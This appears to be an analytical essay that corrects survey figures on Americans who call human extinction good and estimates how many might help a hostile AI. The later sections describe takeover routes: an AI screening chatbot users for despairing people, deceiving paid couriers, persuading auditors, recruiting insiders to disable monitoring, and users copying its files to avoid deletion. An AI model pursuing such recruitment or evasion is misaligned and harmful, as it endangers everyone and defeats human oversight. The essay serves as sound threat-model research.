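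Mercer found signs of AI in only 1% of written answers in the November 2024 survey. Some were easy to spot because they included phrases such as "As an AI". Mercer may have missed less obvious ones, and AI tools have improved a lot since then.

AI-generated answers may distort the extinction question in the opposite direction from random clicking. A commercial chatbot would probably answer that human extinction would be bad, unless its user told it to say something else. If 10% of answers came from chatbots and all of them were "bad", an observed share of 6.8% for "good" would mean a true share of about 7.6% among the human participants. Chatbots are unlikely to have affected the July 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, which took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

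### Correcting the 6.8%

Random answers pull every percentage toward the result that pure guessing would produce. With three options, that is one third. Let *t* be the true share of attentive people who think extinction would be good, and *c* the share of all participants who answer at random. The observed share is then

(1 − *c*)*t* + *c*/3.

Solving for the true share gives

*t* = (observed share − *c*/3)/(1 − *c*).

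In the 2024 survey, 6.8% of participants answered "good". If 10% of participants were answering at random, they would have contributed about 3.3 percentage points of this, and the true share would be (0.068 − 0.033)/0.9, or about 3.9%. If 20% were answering at random, the true share would be only about 0.2%. If 20.4% were, they would account for all the "good" answers.

The correction barely changes the share answering "neither good nor bad", because 27.1% is already close to the third that random answering would produce. If 10% of respondents answered at random, the true share would be 26.4%, and the share for "bad" would rise from 66.1% to 69.7%. Careless clicking is therefore a much better explanation for people who seem to welcome extinction than for people who seem not to mind it.

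But careless respondents do not always spread their answers evenly across the options. Westwood and colleagues found that many choose the midpoint of a scale, which would make "good" less than a third of careless answers. Others choose the first option, and Coleman and colleagues list "good" first when they describe the question. Some of Mercer's respondents answered an open question about politics with phrases such as "Very good" or "Good service". Such respondents might well tick "good" when asked about extinction. The table shows the true share under different assumptions.

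| Careless share of participants | A fifth of them choose "good" | A third choose "good" | Half choose "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 4.5% | 2.1% | Impossible |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.2% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means careless participants alone would have given more "good" answers than the researchers observed. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If 10% of participants were careless and their answers were evenly spread, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 8%.

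The correction also applies only to attentive people. If careless participants have different views, as Kalmoe and Mason suspect they do about violence, the share of the whole sample who think extinction would be good will differ from the corrected figure. With 10% of participants careless, that share would be 3.5% if none of them truly thought extinction would be good and 5.5% if a fifth of them did.

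### How many participants were careless?

The two American surveys found almost the same share of "good" answers, although only the first had a reported attention check. This similarity is weak evidence against careless clicking, because if the 13 recruits the check removed had stayed and answered at random, the share would have risen only from 6.5% to about 8.3%, too small a difference to detect with these samples. Everyone in the first two experiments by Westwood and colleagues had passed an attention check before reading the stories, and many still couldn't name the state.

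The 2024 ranking of eight social issues offers a better clue, because Coleman and colleagues showed the issues in random order. Participants who shuffled them carelessly or left them in place would be equally likely to put any issue at any rank. Among those participants, each issue would have an average rank of 4.5 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 5.25. But participants as a whole agreed closely about car crashes, which had an average rank of 6.67 and a variance of 1.93.

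If a share *c* ranked the issues at random, and the variance among the others was *v*, the expected variance for the whole sample would be

(1 − *c*)*v* + 5.25*c* + 4.71*c*/(1 − *c*).

The last term reflects the distance between the two groups' average ranks, and 4.71 is the square of 6.67 − 4.5. If *c* were 20%, the last two terms would add up to 2.23, so the total would exceed the observed 1.93 even if every attentive participant had given car crashes the same rank. If the attentive participants' ranks had a standard deviation of 1, *c* would be about 10%. With a standard deviation of 1.2, *c* would be between 5% and 6%.

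These limits are approximate, because a few dozen careless people could by chance have ranked car crashes unusually low. People may also take more or less care with a ranking than with a simple question. But a careless share of 5% to 10% fits the data much better than 20%. If that share is right and the careless answers were evenly spread, about 4% to 5% of attentive participants would call extinction good.

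### Jokes, protest and embarrassment

The ranking can't detect people who pay attention but deliberately give a false answer. Westwood and colleagues looked for such people by asking about shark bites, which are so rare that most people who claim to have had one are probably joking. They classed 2.7% of their YouGov sample as trolls, people who give false answers for fun. A third of these had named the right state. If 2.7% of the 251 participants in the 2024 extinction survey were trolls and all of them chose "good", they would account for about 7 of the 17 "good" answers. This is the maximum at that rate, since some trolls would choose another answer.

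An answer can also express a feeling about something else, like the young Americans' vote for a giant meteor in 2016. Good Morning America reports that the Public Religion Research Institute has asked since 2021 whether "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country because things have gone so far off track. Agreement was 15% at first and later reached 23%. Some people probably agreed out of anger at the state of the country, whether or not they wanted violence.

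One kind of expressive answer about violence is "partisan cheerleading", where people defend whatever seems to help their side. Westwood and colleagues identified 3.6% of the YouGov sample as cheerleaders, and they were more likely than others to endorse violence. But removing both cheerleaders and trolls lowered average support only from 1.42 to 1.39 on a five-point scale. Neither group explains much of the measured support, although both could matter more when only 17 people gave the answer of interest.

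Some people who think extinction would be good may be too ashamed to say so. If 10% of participants answered at random, the true share could be as high as 6.8% only if more than two in five of the people who hold this view hid it. This seems unlikely in an anonymous online survey, where people have little reason to hide their views. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that people who generally want to make a good impression reported less support for violence. But approving of everyone's death could be more embarrassing than approving of an attack on a political opponent, and nobody has tested whether people conceal it.

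### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would start with a random sample, since bogus respondents can't sign themselves up for one. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a company that uses both random and opt-in samples. Even if they are right about polls in general, random samples have a particular advantage for measuring rare opinions, as the Holocaust question showed.

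The researchers should show "good" first to half the participants and last to the other half, and offer "don't know" as a separate answer. Trap questions would help to estimate the share of careless participants, if the results are published with and without those who fail them. The researchers should not ask for names and addresses. When Mercer did so to match people to voter records, the screened sample got worse, because many honest people refused and many bogus respondents complied. Someone with a shameful opinion would have another reason to refuse.

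Everyone who answers "good" should then explain why in their own words. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a research institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people about their answers. Most who had said "yes" to political violence or the use of force had misunderstood the question. Some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure or had been thinking of historical struggles abroad. The conversation also seems to have changed some people's opinions, so researchers should record the first answer before asking follow-up questions.

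Asking about specific scenarios would show what people are approving of. The survey could describe a gradual end through falling birth rates, an engineered pandemic, and replacement by AI, each with the same three answers. Participants should see only one scenario at first, so that the others don't influence their answer.

The researchers should also ask the same people again a few weeks later. Suppose that attentive people give the same answer both times and careless people choose at random each time. A careless person has a one in three chance of saying "good" in the first interview and a one in nine chance of saying it in both. If *o* is the share who say "good" in the first interview, *r* the share who say it both times, and *c* the share who are careless, then *o* − *r* = 2*c*/9, so *c* = 4.5(*o* − *r*).

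If 10% of respondents answered carelessly, about two thirds of the 6.8% who first answered "good" would repeat that answer, compared with only about a third if 20% answered carelessly. People who sincerely changed their minds would make the estimate of careless answers too high, and people who repeated a joke answer would make it too low, so the written explanations would still matter.

Finally, the sample would have to be much larger than those of Coleman and colleagues. If the true share is 2%, a random sample of 251 would contain about five people who think extinction would be good. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 100, enough to compare their reasons, and would estimate the share with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points.

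## From survey answers to possible allies of a hostile AI

In the two American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 6.7% of participants said that human extinction would be good. The United States had about 269.8 million adults in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026), so the same share of all American adults is about 18 million people.

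That is a rough estimate of how many people hold an opinion, not of how many would help an AI kill everyone. Even as an estimate of opinion it is probably too high, because correcting for careless answers lowers the central figure to between 11 and 13.5 million. Before that correction, sampling error alone gives a range of about 13 to 25 million.

### From an opinion to sustained help

A person who answers "good" would become an ally of a hostile AI only if they also wanted extinction soon. The survey question covered the next hundred years, so a 50-year-old could answer "good" while picturing extinction after their own death. They would also have to accept killing, since extinction within a few years would kill nearly everyone they know.

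They would then have to trust the AI. Some advocates of extinction argue that forests and animals would recover without us, but someone who hopes for this has little reason to think that a hostile AI would leave the forests standing. Finally, they would have to help the AI, probably by doing something illegal, and keep doing it without losing their nerve or telling anyone.

The published polls on extinction and AI don't seem to measure the later steps, so the rates in this table are invented and only illustrate how much the result depends on them. Each rate is a share of the people who got past the step above it.

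| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants extinction soon | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Accepts killing people to bring it about | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Trusts an AI to do it | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Does something to help | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Keeps helping for as long as necessary | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| People left out of 18 million | 0.2 | 270 | 40,500 |

The result ranges from probably nobody to the population of a small town. The highest figure is 225,000 times the lowest, although no single rate differs by more than a factor of 50 between the low and high columns. The middle column is not a best estimate, because there is no evidence to base one on.

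The starting figure matters little by comparison. If 11 million people thought extinction would be good instead of 18 million, the middle result would fall from 270 to 165. Even a perfect survey of that opinion would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of the number of allies. Evidence on how many people act would be much more useful, because the guesses for that step vary the most.

Calculations of this kind are also easy to bias. Anyone who wants a smaller answer can add another step, such as having a useful skill, and multiply by another small percentage. People who already want extinction soon and accept killing are unusual, and may be much readier to act than most people who answered "good", so picturing an ordinary person at every step can make the answer too small.

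### Radical opinions and radical acts

Research on terrorism offers some evidence about the step from opinion to action. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that radical opinions and radical acts are separate phenomena, and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through people who sympathize with it and people who think violence in its defense is justified, to people who feel personally obliged to take part in the violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and a person can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

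Under this scheme, a person who says extinction would be good is at most a sympathizer, because they have approved of an outcome but said nothing about violence.

McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and the United Kingdom, or about 50,000 adults in each country, said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified. The number who had taken part in jihadist action was perhaps in the hundreds, and 500 people would be 1% of 50,000.

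The 99% could be too high or too low, because it comes from comparing two rough totals rather than from tracking which individuals acted. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, reports internet polls from 2016 in which 8% to 10% of American Muslims gave one of those two answers. That would nearly double the number of people who justify violence and roughly halve the share who act. But polls overcount rare and shocking opinions. If four in five of the 50,000 had answered carelessly or misunderstood the question, the same 500 people would be 5% of those who really held the view.

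The people who answered "good" had not been asked about killing, whereas the 50,000 had said that killing civilians could be justified. Taking 1% of 18 million, which gives 180,000, is therefore not a sound way to estimate the number of allies.

The size of the gap also varies with the behavior. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5% had ever attempted suicide, a ratio of one in nine. In another study, 91% of students reported having had homicidal thoughts, and hardly any of them can have acted on them. Helping to end humanity is presumably closer to murder than to the other behaviors in this research, but we have no record of such attempts to calculate a rate from.

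People with the most developed opinions are not always the most likely to act. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have attended university, held a job and joined political protests. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam, and had often been drawn in by peer pressure and a code of honor that rewarded violence. By analogy, a philosopher with a careful argument for extinction may be less dangerous than a lonely person with almost no argument.

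Opportunity also affects whether people act on their views. For months, Humam al-Balawi, a doctor, only praised jihad on the internet. Then Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to contact militants. The militants offered him a bomb vest, and he used it to kill several CIA officers at a base in Khost, Afghanistan. According to McCauley, al-Balawi had written that he would be ashamed to refuse the vest once it was offered.

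His case is a reason to doubt that rates from terrorism research would apply to possible allies of a hostile AI. People who welcome extinction have few organizations to join and nobody to give them the means to act, so nearly all of them now stay at the bottom of the action pyramid. An AI might give them instructions, money and a sense of being needed. On the other hand, most recruits to terrorism join through friends and relatives and gain status in a community that will remember them, whereas nobody would be left to admire anyone who helped end humanity.

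### People who act before they believe

Many people join violent groups without first sharing the group's opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko write that some join to help a friend or lover who already belongs, to win status, or to escape personal problems, while others are drawn in by small favors that gradually lead to larger ones. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman, whose work they review, found people who adopted a radical ideology only after friends or family had brought them into a militant group. Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen, whose similar model McCauley discusses, also list salaries and protection among the motives.

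Opinion surveys would miss all these people, because a poll taken the year before they joined would have recorded them as neutral or even as opponents.

Terrorists who act alone are the main challenge to the idea that opinions rarely lead to action, because no group pushes them into acting. McCauley and Moskalenko think there may be two types. Some are isolated, often depressed people with a grievance and experience with weapons, who resemble school attackers. Others are socially connected people who feel so much sympathy for victims that they feel compelled to act. Their example of the second type is Clayton Waagner, who made his decision while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats.

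This kind of sympathy could matter for the pool of possible allies, because compassion for animals or for people who suffer can lead someone to think that extinction would be good. Very few compassionate people become violent, and McCauley and Moskalenko consider both types rare. But people who don't hate humanity could also help to end it.

### How rare an attitude can a survey rule out?

Suppose that a pollster asks a random sample whether they would help an AI to cause human extinction, and nobody says yes. The true share could still be above zero. If a share *p* of the population would say yes, the probability that *n* randomly chosen people all say no is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

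(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Respondents, none of whom say yes | Share that could still say yes | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.2% | 3.2 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 405,000 |
| 23,000 | 0.013% | 35,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2,700 |

The 2024 extinction survey had 251 participants, and a typical national poll has one or two thousand. A survey would need about 300,000 respondents to rule out that one in 100,000 people holds a given view, and one in 100,000 American adults is still about 2,700 people.

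In practice a survey could not get even this far, because some people would say yes without meaning it. If one person in 100,000 would truly help a hostile AI and one in 1,000 ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, a survey of 300,000 people would produce about 3 sincere answers and 300 false ones. An error rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic, since 10% of respondents in one Pew survey claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Sincere helpers would also have good reason to say no.

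Surveys can therefore show that willingness to help is rare, but they can't show that it is rare enough to be safe.

### Would a few helpers be enough?

One reason to worry less is that polls greatly overstate how many people would help a hostile AI. Some of the 18 million did not mean their answer, and most of the others would presumably stop at one of the later steps. But an AI might need only a handful of helpers, and the United States could have a few thousand even if 99,999 adults in 100,000 would refuse.

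These arguments are compatible. The pool could be a ten-thousandth of the headline figure, or 1,800 people, and still be large enough. The disagreement is about what the AI would need them to do. One person can rent a server or collect a parcel. Switching off the monitoring at an AI company requires someone with the right job, so an AI developer who accepts extinction matters more than a member of the public who does. Building factories and power stations would take many thousands of people, far more than the numbers in the middle column of the table.

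The AI would also have to find its helpers. If one adult in 100,000 were willing to help and the AI approached adults at random, it would contact about 100,000 people for each ally it found. Even if only one in 1,000 of the others reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 100 reports per ally.

An AI that already talks to the public could search more discreetly. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Some of them presumably reveal despair or hatred of other people without being asked. An AI could wait for such remarks and mention its purpose only to the people who made them, although the company running it might notice.

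### Could an AI enlarge the pool?

More people might also be willing to help an AI if it could change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. They did not know which they were talking to. Afterwards they rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

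Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI moved about 13 points toward the position. The shift was 4.7 points with ordinary members of the public, 6.9 with professional canvassers, and 8.3 with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. It was 9.7 with debaters who returned after coaching against the AI that had beaten them. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

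The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was giving them false information.

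In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations about four and a half months after those conversations.

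The experiments weren't about extinction, so they don't show that an AI could persuade anyone to welcome it. If 48% of the Americans who think extinction would be bad changed their minds after a conversation, that would be about 87 million people, which is absurd. Listeners give up nothing by accepting a different policy, but accepting extinction means accepting their own death and their children's. Knowing more facts may also help an AI less when the question is about values. Views on extinction can change, though. In the 2019 experiments, a short text doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but that shift was away from welcoming it.

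A single 14-minute conversation is also a weak test of what an AI could do with someone who talks to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

### Moving sympathizers to act

An AI looking for helpers might gain more from people who already agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

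The researchers found no correlation between how much an approach changed attitudes and how much it increased signatures. Filling a conversation with information about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. However, the second study compared only eight approaches, too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation.

In an exploratory analysis, they also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. Signing a petition is legal and takes little effort, but if the same pattern held for extinction, the existing sympathizers would be the ones to worry about. In the middle column of the table, raising the share who act from 1% to 2% would double the number of allies to 540. To get the same increase by persuasion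 alone, an AI would have to convince another 18 million Americans that extinction would be good.

Beliefs about what other people think could have a similar effect. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to these beliefs, which can encourage or discourage political violence. Someone who has kept quiet about wanting humanity gone might feel bolder after reading that 18 million others agree, so a headline that inflates the number could itself do harm.

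### The people in the middle

Across the two American surveys, 26% answered "neither good nor bad", which would be about 70 million adults. An AI seems most likely to find converts among them. If 2% of them came to think extinction would be good, the 18 million would grow by 1.4 million.

But many of these people probably have no opinion, and some rated extinction as bad when they answered the next question. Someone with no settled view may be easy to talk into a different survey answer but still be unwilling to risk prison for it. Even people who really are indifferent to the fate of the species may care a great deal about their own lives and families.

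Indifferent people may matter more as bystanders, because a hostile AI would benefit if those who noticed something suspicious didn't bother to report it. The surveys don't show how many would stay silent, and someone who thinks extinction would be neither good nor bad might still call the police about a neighbor with a laboratory in the garage.

### Helpers who don't want extinction

An AI does not need sympathizers if it can pay people, win their loyalty or deceive them. A courier who delivers a package for a fee has no reason to ask whether the customer is human. Someone attached to a chatbot might believe it means no harm and copy its files to save it from deletion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that an AI with misaligned goals could persuade its auditors. Those auditors could make the wrong decision even if they were devoted to human survival.

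Far more people must be willing to do a harmless-looking job for money than to knowingly help end humanity. For most tasks, an AI would therefore have little reason to look for people who welcome extinction, and approaching them would reveal its goal.

Sympathizers would be more useful to a hostile AI than deceived helpers once the purpose of the work was obvious. A courier who learns what is in the package can refuse to deliver it and warn others, and an auditor who discovers the deception can correct the mistake, but a person who wants everyone dead would carry on. How much the pool of sympathizers matters therefore depends on whether an AI's plan would ever require help from someone who knows what the result will be.
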